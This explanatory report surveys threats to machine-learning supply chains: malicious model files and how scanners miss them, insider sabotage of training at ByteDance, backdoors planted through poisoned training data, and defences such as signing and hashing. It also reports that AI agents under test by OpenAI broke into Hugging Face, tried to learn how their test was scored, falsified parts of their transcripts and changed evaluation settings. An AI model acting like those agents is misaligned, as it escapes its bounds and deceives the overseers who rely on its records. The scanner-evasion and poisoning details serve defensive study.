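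Adding all 133 to the denylist would help only until someone found more. It could also block legitimate models, since whether a function is harmful often depends on how the file uses it. For example, `getattr`, which looks up a property of an object by name, made up 91% of the suspicious function uses that MalHug found, but Zhao and colleagues saw no malicious use among them.

A scanner can also miss code because it doesn't open the file the same way the framework does. Frameworks accept many kinds of archive and compression, some for compatibility with old files. Liu and colleagues found 22 routes by which five frameworks could load a pickle file, and all the scanners missed malicious files on 19 of them.

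The models that ReversingLabs found evaded PickleScan, the open-source tool behind Hugging Face's own pickle check, because their pickle files were broken partway through. PickleScan stopped with an error when it reached the damage and reported no dangerous functions. Python follows the instructions in order, so it ran the hostile code before it reached the same error. Hugging Face changed PickleScan to handle broken files, but Liu and colleagues later found nine other ways to make scanners fail with an error, seven of which worked against every scanner they tested.

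Allowlists avoid the problem of unknown functions but reject many good models, as PickleBall did. Hugging Face uses both an allowlist and a blocklist, and leaves users to judge any function on neither. Liu and colleagues doubt that most users know enough to do this.

An allowlist also works only if an approved name still refers to the approved code. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) replaced an approved Python module with a hostile one, so the model file named only approved functions. They tested three attacks on ten scanners and four model hubs, and the module replacement had the highest evasion rate, 63% across the scanners. It also got past PyTorch's weights-only loader.

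The 63% figure probably overstates the danger of downloading a single model file, because the malicious module must already be in the victim's Python environment when the model loads. The attacker must therefore also deliver the module, for example through a malicious package. None of the scanners checks that environment, which matters most to an owner who relies on a scanner to approve models but lets anyone install packages on the same machine.

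### How ModelShield watches a model

A *dynamic* scanner avoids these lists by loading the model and observing what happens. A hostile file can hide the name of a function, but it still needs system calls to open files, start programs or use the network. But ordinary models make thousands of system calls too. Ali and Case cite an earlier study that monitored models as they loaded, in which 84% of the models flagged were harmless.

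ModelShield narrows this down by working out which operation caused each system call. It first identifies the model's format and chooses one of five prepared software environments. If the model needs an input, ModelShield makes one, such as a random image. It then replaces the framework's loading and prediction functions with wrappers that do the same work but also assign an identifier to the operation. Monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel attach this identifier to every system call the operation makes. If the operation starts another thread or process, ModelShield links that thread or process to the operation.

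*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a reverse shell that someone uploaded on 27 March 2026, disguised as a Qwen2 model. The model should have needed about 300 MB of weights, but its file was 10.2 KB. When ModelShield loaded the file, the loading function started a shell, which started further processes, the last of which connected to a server in Singapore. ModelShield traced the connection back through four processes to the model file. By then the model had been online for three days, and Hugging Face's scanners had either reported no issue or not finished checking it.

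ModelShield compares the recorded calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. One pattern for credential theft matches when a model opens a sensitive file, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends data over that connection. For some patterns, ModelShield also checks that the amount sent roughly matches the amount read, allowing for encodings that make the data up to twice as large. Reading a sensitive file usually doesn't trigger an alarm by itself, because ordinary libraries sometimes do that too.

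### How the scanners compare

Ali and Case compared ModelShield with four static scanners on the 41 malicious models from their own search and on the set of models that Kellas and colleagues had used to test PickleBall.

| Scanner | Found among ModelShield's own 41 | Found among the PickleBall test's 84 | False alarms on 252 benign models | Median time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 (29%) | 75 (89%) | 16 | 2.33 seconds |
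| PickleScan | 23 (56%) | 79 (94%) | 16 | 0.07 seconds |
| Fickling | 33 (80%) | 2 (2%) | 252 | 0.06 seconds |
| ModelAudit | 38 (93%) | 82 (98%) | 91 | 2.45 seconds |
| ModelShield | 41 (100%) | 47 (56%) | 0 | 12.34 seconds |

The column for the 41 models is unfair to the other scanners. The set includes only models that ModelShield found, so ModelShield could not score less than 100%. The 84 files favour static scanners in the same way, because scanners had already flagged nearly all of them. These biases probably explain much of the change in ranking between the two columns. Fickling's results vary because it reads plain pickle files well but can't open PyTorch's usual archives. It also flagged every benign model in the test.

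ModelShield missed 37 of the 84 malicious files, but many of these misses matter little. Twenty-three files ran harmlessly, usually because they only printed a message. Four others were defective, and one contained no malicious code. The remaining nine misses are more serious. Four of these files were written for Windows, and five needed packages that ModelShield's environments lacked. ModelShield caught those five once Ali and Case installed the packages.

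Ali and Case ran a fairer test on 10,000 models from the hub, using all the static scanners. Together the scanners flagged 565 models, and manual inspection confirmed that eight were malicious. ModelShield found five of the eight. Of the three it missed, two crashed before their code ran, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it. The number of malicious models that every tool missed is unknown.

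The 557 false alarms show why a scanner can do well in a test and still be hard to use on a hub. If a share $p$ of models is malicious, and a scanner catches a share $r$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the share of its alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}.$$

In the PickleBall test, a quarter of the files were malicious, and 83% of PickleScan's alarms were correct. With the same $r$ and $f$ but only eight malicious models in 10,000, about 1% of its alarms would be correct. A person reviewing them would see roughly 80 harmless models for each malicious one, and might soon stop looking closely.

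ModelShield's most useful result is therefore that it raised no false alarms, though 252 models are too few to show that its false-alarm rate is zero. A scanner that wrongly flagged one model in 100 would still have about an 8% chance of raising none in that test.

Ali and Case also say that none of ModelShield's misses came from failing to recognise harmful behaviour it had observed, which is true of the PickleBall test but not of one of the 41 models. ModelShield first classified that model as benign. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then reviewed the recorded system calls of 10,000 supposedly harmless models and found that this one ran an operating-system command. The researchers added a pattern for it, bringing the total to 195. This suggests that the patterns will need regular additions, as denylists do, although an attacker has fewer ways to vary system calls than function names.

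ModelShield caught all 29 evasion techniques that Ali and Case took from earlier research, including 25 from Liu and colleagues. ModelAudit, the best-performing static scanner in the test, caught 19. Every test file tried to do something visible as soon as the model loaded or ran, the situation that suits ModelShield best.

ModelShield should be fast enough for a hub to use. It finished 90% of its scans within 35.5 seconds, not counting download time. One copy can check about 4,856 models a day, so it would need almost two years to cover the 3.27 million repositories that Malspark searched, but 100 copies could cover them in a week.

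### What ModelShield can't see

ModelShield observes only what a model does during the scan. Hostile code triggered only by a certain date, input or type of machine may stay inactive, and code written for Windows won't work in ModelShield's Linux environments. A static scanner might still find such code in the file, so Ali and Case recommend using both kinds of scanner.

Malspark's five models would probably have evaded both. ModelShield doesn't load GGUF files, and a chat template that adds text to a conversation makes no suspicious system call. The harm comes later, when a person or an agent follows the text's instructions. Scanners that look for dangerous functions in pickle files wouldn't find anything either. Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, checks for suspicious templates and for data after the end of the weights, and can rebuild the file without the hidden data.

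Backdoors in a model's weights are even harder to detect. A backdoored model can make the same system calls as a clean one, and its file needs no forbidden functions or hidden data, so none of the scanners described here would catch it.

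## Have attackers used these routes to corrupt models or data?

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far in laboratories. These tests show that an attack can work, but not that anyone has used it on a victim. Intruders have broken into real machines that hold models and data, but they may only have copied files, even when they could have changed a model. Stronger evidence would be a case in which investigators found that someone had altered another person's data, weights or training code.

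The clearest candidate for an attack that used these routes to corrupt models or data comes from a dispute at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Malicious models on public hubs don't qualify because the uploaders altered their own copies, and the October attack on LiteLLM is known only to have stolen credentials.

### Sabotaged training runs at ByteDance

In August 2024 ByteDance dismissed Keyu Tian, an intern in its commercial technology team. The case became public in October, when users on Chinese social media claimed that hostile code had spread to more than 8,000 chips and might have cost tens of millions of dollars, according to ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs*. ByteDance confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with training runs for a research project, but said that its main AI model, Doubao, was unaffected and the rumoured figures were seriously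 exaggerated.

In November the company sued Tian for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus expenses and a public apology. It claimed that he tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources (TechNode, 2024).

Colleagues made more serious allegations. *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, an unsigned report written after Tian won a prize at a leading AI conference, accused him of altering checkpoints, PyTorch's code and other people's trained weights. In October 2026, after Tian gave his own account on a podcast, five people signed a similar statement. iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked the public profiles of three signatories and found that two were joint first authors of Goku, ByteDance's video-generation model. The allegations no longer rest only on anonymous accounts, but they still come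 from one side of the dispute.

TMTPost's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* compares the accounts, which agree on little except that Tian interfered with someone's training runs.

| | ByteDance | Tian | The five signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | June and July 2024 | About ten days, around five times | March to the end of July 2024 |
| What he did | Wrote and altered code to attack training runs | Used a program written by GPT to stop or stall jobs | Altered weights and PyTorch's code, misused checkpoints and stopped jobs |
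| Whom it affected | A research project in his team | One other intern | Everyone working on Goku and on LlamaGen, an image generator |
| Why | He was unhappy with the allocation of resources | The other intern was taking colleagues' GPUs and stopping their jobs | His own project was short of GPUs |

The disagreement about Tian's method matters most here. Stopping a job wastes time and money but leaves the last checkpoint intact. If the signatories are right, Tian also corrupted the weights, the training code and the way the program read its data.

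They date the first attack to March 2024. LlamaGen used T5, a language model, to turn written descriptions into numbers that guided image generation. According to the statement, Tian mixed random noise into T5's weights, then rescaled them to their original overall size. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) instead describes noise in T5's stored outputs, so the accounts differ on whether he changed the model or data derived from it. LlamaGen's lead author fixed the problem by downloading T5 again from Hugging Face but did not find the cause.

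The signatories say that Goku became the main target between May and July. Its training ran on many machines, and a part of PyTorch called the distributed sampler divided the data between them. Normally, every machine shuffles the data with the same seed, which ensures that each one takes different examples. The altered version took the seed from each machine's clock, so the machines shuffled the data differently. The job then repeated some examples and skipped others, and nobody could reproduce a run to find the fault.

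Other files allegedly changed the arithmetic. One sometimes reversed the sign in the training rule, giving

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \nabla_w L,$$

which moves the weights in the direction that makes the model worse. Another enlarged the gradients but reported normal values to the monitoring software. These changes resemble the hostile-library attacks that researchers have demonstrated, but they would make a run fail rather than plant a backdoor.

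The statement also accuses Tian of using checkpoints to plant a hidden way of logging in, which would set off later attacks automatically. A pickle-based checkpoint could do this when a program loads it. ByteDance's notice mentions altered code but not checkpoints or weights.

### How the ByteDance team found the changes

The signatories say Goku's training at first stopped every day or two, and later could hardly run for two or three hours. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it around the clock. With so many machines involved, the fault could have been in the hardware, network, data or code. Tian attended the debugging meetings, and the signatories say he changed his code to avoid whatever his colleagues planned to check next.

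On 30 July a team member investigating one machine found strange changes to PyTorch's data-loading code. The changes were inside a container, where the team's version-control system did not record them, and the installation script had restored the files' original modification times. The machine's login records showed only its owner and Tian. Tian said he had wanted to study the code. The next day another colleague found apparent sabotage scripts in Tian's personal folder, and the team matched them to the failures of the previous months.

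Tian had not publicly answered these detailed claims by 15 October 2026, according to Huxiu.

The court case was still open that month. The first court had ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan and an apology, and ByteDance appealed. Reports differ on whether he must give up his wages on top of the 500,000 yuan. iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) cites Bloomberg, which saw the ruling and reported that he must also forfeit all his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of wages plus some of the company's legal costs, which suggests that the wages are part of the sum.

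The interference Tian admits could be enough for a breach of contract, so the ruling does not confirm the other allegations. The evidence that someone corrupted training code is strong, because ByteDance says it happened and the signatories have published examples. The evidence that someone altered weights is weaker, consisting of an account from a named but partisan source, a code listing and a fault that disappeared when the team replaced the file. In either case, the attacker was an insider who seems to have needed no software vulnerability. ByteDance says the damage did not reach its official projects.

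### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

The intruders at Hugging Face had far wider reach, but the company found no corrupted models. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that they got in through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's servers process uploaded datasets, and a dataset could run code during processing through its loading script or a template in its configuration.

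This gave the agents control of a program on one processing machine. They then took over the machine itself, collected credentials for cloud services and internal clusters, and used them to enter several clusters over a weekend. They reached a limited set of internal datasets. By the fourth day they had also got into the internal network and source control, the system that stores the company's code, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Someone able to change code there could have put malware into software that many machine-learning projects install.

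Hugging Face says it verified that its container images and published packages were clean. For public models, datasets and Spaces, it says only that it found no evidence of tampering. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that the company found no unauthorised code change and no database write from the machines it examined, but points out that this doesn't show the agents lacked permission to write. The break-in is therefore good evidence that an intruder can get close to many models, though there is no evidence that the intruder altered any.

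The agents also had little reason to alter a public model. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI's test was scored, which only required reading files.

METR found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts of their work that it evaluated, by making one command look like another. The falsifications were small, but they affected the records that investigators would use to work out what had happened. According to OpenAI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents later ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers and changed evaluation settings.

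*It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024) describes an earlier break-in at Hugging Face, which involved unauthorised access to the secrets that applications on Spaces use to log in to other services. A thief could have replaced a model using any secret that allowed uploads. The tokens stolen through LiteLLM created the same risk.

### What an intruder could do with this access

In *Becoming the Trainer* (2025), Brett Hawkins of IBM's X-Force Red, a team that tests organisations' security by attacking them, examined three places where an intruder can use an engineer's stolen credentials. The first is a training notebook, an interactive document in which engineers write and run code. An attacker who controls one can run code alongside the data. The second is an artifact store, which holds the files that training produces, including checkpoints. The third is a model registry, which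 lists the versions of each model and helps other systems find the one to use.

Hawkins showed that an attacker could copy models from these systems, and that an attacker with write access could replace a stored model file with one that ran hostile code when deployed. This required no kernel flaw or memory-safety error, because the attacker had the engineer's access to the platform. The same write access would let an attacker substitute a backdoored model that contained no hostile code.

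These tests support the worry about the Hugging Face credentials, but they are demonstrations. The tester knew what to look for and wanted to show a result. A real intruder may not recognise a model registry, or may first find something easier to sell.

### Why are there so few known cases?

One explanation is that other crimes pay better. A stolen API key is useful immediately, and a GPU server can start mining cryptocurrency within minutes. An attacker who corrupts a model must still find a way to profit from its wrong answers, and a good backdoor takes planning. The recent attacks fit this explanation fairly well, since the LiteLLM malware searched for credentials and the fake Qwen2 models installed a miner. The miner seems to have earned little, though.

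Profit also explains little of what insiders do. In every account of the ByteDance case, the motive was a quarrel over computing resources. A rival or a resentful employee may want a model to fail even if nobody pays for it.

The other explanation is that owners don't notice corruption, and the ByteDance case gives this some support. If the signatories are right, the LlamaGen team replaced a corrupted file without learning that anyone had tampered with it, and the Goku team spent about two months treating sabotage as a technical fault. Both attacks caused obvious failures, whereas a backdoored model would give its owner less reason to investigate. But one case can't show how often this happens, and the colleagues did recognise the altered code once someone opened the right file.

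Owners may also notice corruption and keep quiet, because a company with no legal duty to report a failed training run has good reasons not to mention it. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024, but the public learned of the case from rumours two months later.

The number of known cases can't separate these explanations. If $n$ cases take place, owners notice a share $a$ of them, and a share $b$ of those become public, the expected number of public cases is

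$$n \times a \times b.$$

One public case could mean that there was only one attack, or that there were 100, of which owners noticed ten and disclosed one.

Companies could estimate $a$ by planting harmless changes in their own training systems without warning the engineers, then counting how many the engineers found and traced to tampering. If the engineers did this for nearly all of the changes, undetected corruption would probably be rare. If they blamed most of them on hardware or bad settings, the lack of reports would be very weak evidence that corruption is rare.

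Estimating $n$ would require audits of models that nobody already suspects. Suppose auditors examine $m$ randomly chosen models with a method that catches a share $s$ of corrupted ones, and find none. With 95% confidence, the share of corrupted models is then below about

$$\frac{3}{m s}.$$

For example, 300 clean audits with a method that catches half of all corruption would put the limit at 2%. A large hub could still contain many corrupted models within that limit, and $s$ is hard to measure for backdoors that nobody has seen before.

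Even a low rate wouldn't show that attackers prefer theft, because most of them may never have had the chance to corrupt a model. Break-ins where the intruder is known to have had permission to change models would be more informative. Investigators could compare every model the intruder could reach with a copy made before the break-in and stored elsewhere. Repeatedly finding stolen keys and untouched weights would favour the explanation that theft is more profitable. If investigators instead found altered weights that the owners had been using without complaint, that would favour the explanation that corruption happens but goes unnoticed.

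## How can an owner tell that data or weights have been changed?

An attacker may need to change very little. In 2025, researchers used about 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor in language models of very different sizes. An owner who reads a sample of the training data would probably miss those documents. Comparing files with a trusted record works much better, but it reveals only changes made after the record was created.

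### A backdoor from 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Half of them were trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight, so the largest models in that group were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion weights, were trained on about 10 or 40 tokens per weight. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data and ran each combination of model size, amount of training data and number of poisoned documents three times.

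Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this with *perplexity*, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended above 200, but 100 documents were not enough to implant the backdoor.

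Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, so the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the data. The same was true of fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a smaller dataset), where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

The study's findings are limited because gibberish is a simple behaviour and the researchers did not test whether the backdoor survives *post-training*, the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German. According to Anthropic, getting any text into a training set was already harder for attackers than getting in enough of it, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion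 of one web page could make that page longer.

People who cite the study sometimes leave out these limits. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif writes that about 250 documents can compromise language models "across all model and dataset sizes". The study tested no models above 13 billion weights, and many current models are far larger.

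### More harmful backdoors have needed more data

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor on models that operate a computer by writing commands, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. The trigger was meant to make the model write a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. They poisoned only the original training text, then put each model through three stages of clean post-training.

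The backdoor survived when 0.1% of the text was poisoned. The largest model, with 4 billion weights, wrote the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests. The trigger in that test was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user might type for ordinary reasons. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols hidden in other text, the figure was 10.5%.

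That 0.1% is roughly 500,000 documents. The researchers also tried smaller amounts, with one training run for each row below. These runs all used the rare string.

| Weights | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Share of the data | Requests where the backdoor worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
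| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Three more runs with 250 documents and the file-path trigger also gave 0.0%, so 250 documents is not a general threshold for backdoors. The table doesn't show whether the number of documents or their share matters more, because 50,000 documents worked well in one model and badly in two others. Much of this variation could be due to chance, since three runs of the same 4-billion-weight model at the 0.1% level ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

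For fine-tuning, *SilentCall* (2026) gives clearer evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters. Across 161 runs on one model, no backdoor worked reliably with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples.

An attacker also has to get the documents past the owner's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in training data. They found comments on 3.4% of pages in a large web crawl. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived text extraction and 5.5% of those survived filtering, so the overall chance was

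$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

Placing 250 documents would therefore take attempts on about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider possible with automated commenting.

Some owners use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this removed gibberish attacks like the one in the 250-document study, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

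### What can a spot check find?

Suppose that $k$ of the $N$ documents in a dataset are bad and an owner reads $m$ of them, chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one bad document is about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^m.$$

If 250 of 10 million documents are bad, an owner who reads 10,000 at random has only a 22% chance of finding at least one bad document. The table compares this with two other cases. The 260-million-document row is roughly the size of the dataset for a 13-billion-weight model, if documents average 1,000 tokens.

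| Documents in the dataset | Bad documents | Chance of finding one among 10,000 | Number to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 250 | 22% | about 120,000 |
| 260 million | 250 | 1% | about 3.1 million |
| 10 million | 10,000 | over 99.9% | about 3,000 |

The calculation assumes that the reader recognises a bad document. A reader would probably notice a page that turns into gibberish, but Hu and colleagues' most effective documents looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a software change that mentioned the attacker's command as a routine step. A reader who recognises only half of the bad documents has to read twice as many documents for the same chance of finding one.

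Software can search every document, which avoids the sampling problem. Hu and colleagues expect filters to detect little in their documents. However, every document contained a command with the same web address, so an owner could search for addresses that recur in such commands. This search would still produce false alarms, because legitimate installation guides also repeat such commands.

Some changes are almost impossible to see. Alberti, Pondenkandath and colleagues (2018), in *Are You Tampering With My Data?*, altered one pixel in every picture of one category, such as aeroplanes. Someone checking 50 random pictures from a dataset with ten equal categories would almost certainly come across an altered one, but would probably not notice the pixel. When the researchers made the same change to test pictures from another category, four of the six models they trained mislabelled 74.1% to 98.9%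 of those pictures.

The accuracy curves during training looked normal. The researchers had altered the validation pictures, which an owner uses to check progress, in the same way as the training pictures. An owner should therefore keep some test data from a separate source.

### Comparing files with a record

Changing any byte of a file changes its hash, so comparing hashes would reveal even a single altered pixel, whether or not the owner knows what the attacker was trying to do. But a matching hash proves only that the bytes are the same as when someone recorded the hash, so each check covers only what happened between the recording and the check.

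| Check | How it works | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Compares a file's fingerprint with a recorded one | Changes between the recording and the comparison |
| Signed list of hashes | Also identifies who approved the list | Changes between signing and verification |
| Build record | Lists who built the software, how and from what | The build |
| Dataset record | Lists sources, processing steps and hashes | The recorded steps, and changes between them |
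| Kernel file verification | Checks each part of a file as the kernel loads it from disk | Every load from disk |
| Hardware attestation | A processor signs a hash of the software it has loaded | The moment of measurement, usually at start-up |

An owner can use a *Merkle tree* for a large dataset. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) also uses Merkle trees for models. The owner hashes each document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. A tree for 10 million documents has about 24 levels, so after changing one document, the owner recalculates about 24 hashes instead of reading the entire dataset again.

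A hash can't reveal poisoning that happened before the owner collected the documents. It can protect users of datasets that list web addresses and leave users to download the contents. Gan and Ghodsi cite earlier research in which an attacker could buy an expired web domain and supply different files at the listed addresses. If the dataset's publisher had recorded a hash for each file, users could detect and reject the replacements. The same check would also reject pages that their real owners had edited since the hashes were recorded.

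### Signed models

Someone who can replace a model file may also be able to replace a hash stored next to it, but they can't produce a valid digital signature for the new hash without the signing key. The Open Source Security Foundation's OpenSSF Model Signing format lists the hashes of all a model's files and signs the list. One signature can cover weights, configuration files, tokenisers and datasets (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

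Many developers sign only the weights or the packaged software, which leaves prompt templates open to change. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, signing the complete set of files and checking the signature when the model runs would stop an attack through a template.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, advises developers to sign a model as soon as training ends. If they wait until publication, an insider could alter the model first, and the company would sign the altered version. Users should check the signature just before loading the model.

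Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes that the training job itself sign the model, using keyless signing, and that the signature go in a public log. This makes it harder for an insider to secretly release a model in the company's name, as long as someone at the company watches the log.

More developers now sign their models, but users rarely check the signatures automatically. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models but still calls the feature experimental, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes work to add model signing to Google's Kaggle hub. Checks are still manual when a server downloads a model, according to Kliukovkin's *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026).

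### Records of how someone made a model

*Provenance* records describe where a file came from. One widely used framework for these records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists what a SLSA build record contains, including the identity of the build system, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of the packages it used. Another system, in-toto, uses a signed record for each step in making a file, so a user can check that the expected steps produced it.

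A bill of materials lists a product's components, which helps an owner find every product that includes a faulty package. But *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that the list does not show who or what introduced a change, or whether anyone reviewed it.

The same kind of record can link a model to its training data. If an owner later learns that a dataset was poisoned, they can find every model trained on it. The record does not prevent poisoning, but it could save the owner from retraining everything.

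A record of how a product was built can be accurate even if the product is harmful. Jensen and Wang found that LiteLLM's official pipeline built the malicious version 1.107.0 in October 2026, so a build record would have correctly named that pipeline. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed claims about a model's training and release, but says that detecting subtle backdoors may require tests designed for the task.

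### When the signed model is not the one people run

Many people who run language models on their own machines use a *quantised* copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits. A third party often makes this copy. The developer's signature covers only the original, so users can't use it to check that the copy is faithful. If the third party signs the copy, users learn who made it but not whether that person changed anything else.

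An independent checker could repeat the conversion and compare the hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none supplied the information needed to do this. All of them left out details such as the compiler and its settings, which can change how the program rounds numbers. The GGUF format has no field for these details.

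Exact checks are still possible in many cases. Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings for four repositories and exactly recreated seven of eight quantised files on one common type of processor, and five on another. Publishers could make their files much easier to check by recording more about how they quantised them.

If the hashes differ, a checker has to decide whether the difference is harmless. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as ordinary rounding differences, and a targeted change also escaped their statistical test. The backdoor that Costales and colleagues planted in a photograph classifier changed only about 0.002% of its weights. The two studies used different kinds of model, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that weights nearly identical to the originals are not necessarily safe.

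### Closing the gap between checking and using a file

A file can pass a check and then change before a program reads it. Kliukovkin describes how this can happen in KServe, a system for running models on clusters. Before a model server starts, a separate program downloads the model into a folder that several containers may share. Even if that program verifies the download, another container with access to the folder could alter the model afterwards. If the server restarts but the download program doesn't run again, the server rereads the folder without a new check.

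Checking more often takes time, though careful design can reduce the delay. Kliukovkin found that hashing a model during the download added less than 0.1% to delivery time, while reading it again afterwards added up to 53%. Gan and Ghodsi hashed models and datasets on the GPU as they loaded, so the check happened closer to use. For models, this was up to 269 times faster than hashing on an ordinary processor. The method can detect changes on disk, but not bits that flip in GPU memory after loading.

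The Linux kernel can also check files using a feature called fs-verity. When the owner turns it on for a file, the file becomes read-only and the kernel builds a Merkle tree over its contents. Each time the kernel loads a page of the file from disk, it compares the page with the tree and returns an error if they don't match. This takes far less time than hashing a whole model before every read. A related feature, dm-verity, protects an entire read-only disk volume.

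Programs that rely on fs-verity still have to confirm that they opened the right file. Someone with permission to write in the folder could rename an unprotected file to take the protected one's place. Copy Fail would also get past fs-verity, because it altered pages after the kernel had loaded and checked them.

Hardware attestation lets an owner check a machine remotely. The processor hashes the software it loads into a protected environment and signs the hash with a key stored in the chip. The owner can refuse to send data or weights unless the hash matches the expected one. However, an attack on the software after it starts may leave the hash unchanged, and the method depends on the chip's key staying secret.

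In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. They placed an inexpensive device between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems. With a stolen key, an attacker could sign a false statement about the software on a machine. The attack requires physical access, so it matters most to an owner who rents machines and does not trust the people who run the data centre.

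### Testing the model's behaviour

A newly trained model has no trusted copy to compare it with, so its owner has to judge it partly by its answers. Ordinary accuracy tests are poor at finding backdoors. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, the poisoned models never wrote the attacker's command in response to a separate set of 300 ordinary requests for commands.

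A tester who doesn't know the trigger may never type it, and even the right trigger may not activate the backdoor. When given the rare string, Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-weight models wrote the attacker's command in only 1.8% of single attempts. A tester who tried the string once on each of 20 requests would have about a 30% chance of seeing the backdoor work.

Some backdoors are easier to find because the attacker used too few clean examples during fine-tuning. In *SilentCall*, models trained this way began to show the hidden behaviour without the trigger, so a tester could catch them without knowing what the trigger was. An attacker can avoid this by including at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones.

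Owners can also test a suspicious dataset by training a model on it, but the result depends on what else is in the training data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a backdoor that made a language model answer in German when the user's name was Michael. In training sets of 30,000 examples, the backdoor worked 58.7% of the time when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and never when all of them were. An owner who tested only the suspicious examples could therefore wrongly conclude that they were harmless. Testing them in the mixture intended for the real model would be safer.

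Tools designed to find backdoors can miss them too. Neural Cleanse failed against some of the attacks described earlier, and a behavioural scanner called BAIT did not flag the models that Rahaman and colleagues had altered.

Passing such a test should make an owner somewhat more confident. Suppose a share $p$ of models has a backdoor, and a test catches a share $s$ of those without ever flagging a clean model. The chance that a model has a backdoor after it passes is

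$$\frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}.$$

If 1% of models have backdoors and a test catches half of them, passing the test lowers a model's chance of having a backdoor from 1% to about 0.5%. The real improvement could be much smaller, because researchers can measure the share of backdoors the test catches only on backdoors they already know about. An attacker with access to the test can also keep adjusting a model until it passes.

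## What limits the harm when hostile code runs?

Hashes, signatures and scanners all miss some attacks, so an owner also has to plan for hostile code that runs. If an attacker gains code execution through an image decoder, a package or a pickle file, the damage depends on what the process is allowed to read, write and contact, and on how hard it is to break out of that process. Wiz advises designers to assume that a vulnerability exists and to include at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine. *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) reports that Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec recommends a similar "assume exploit" approach because the time available for patching is shrinking.

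### Barriers that depend on the host's kernel

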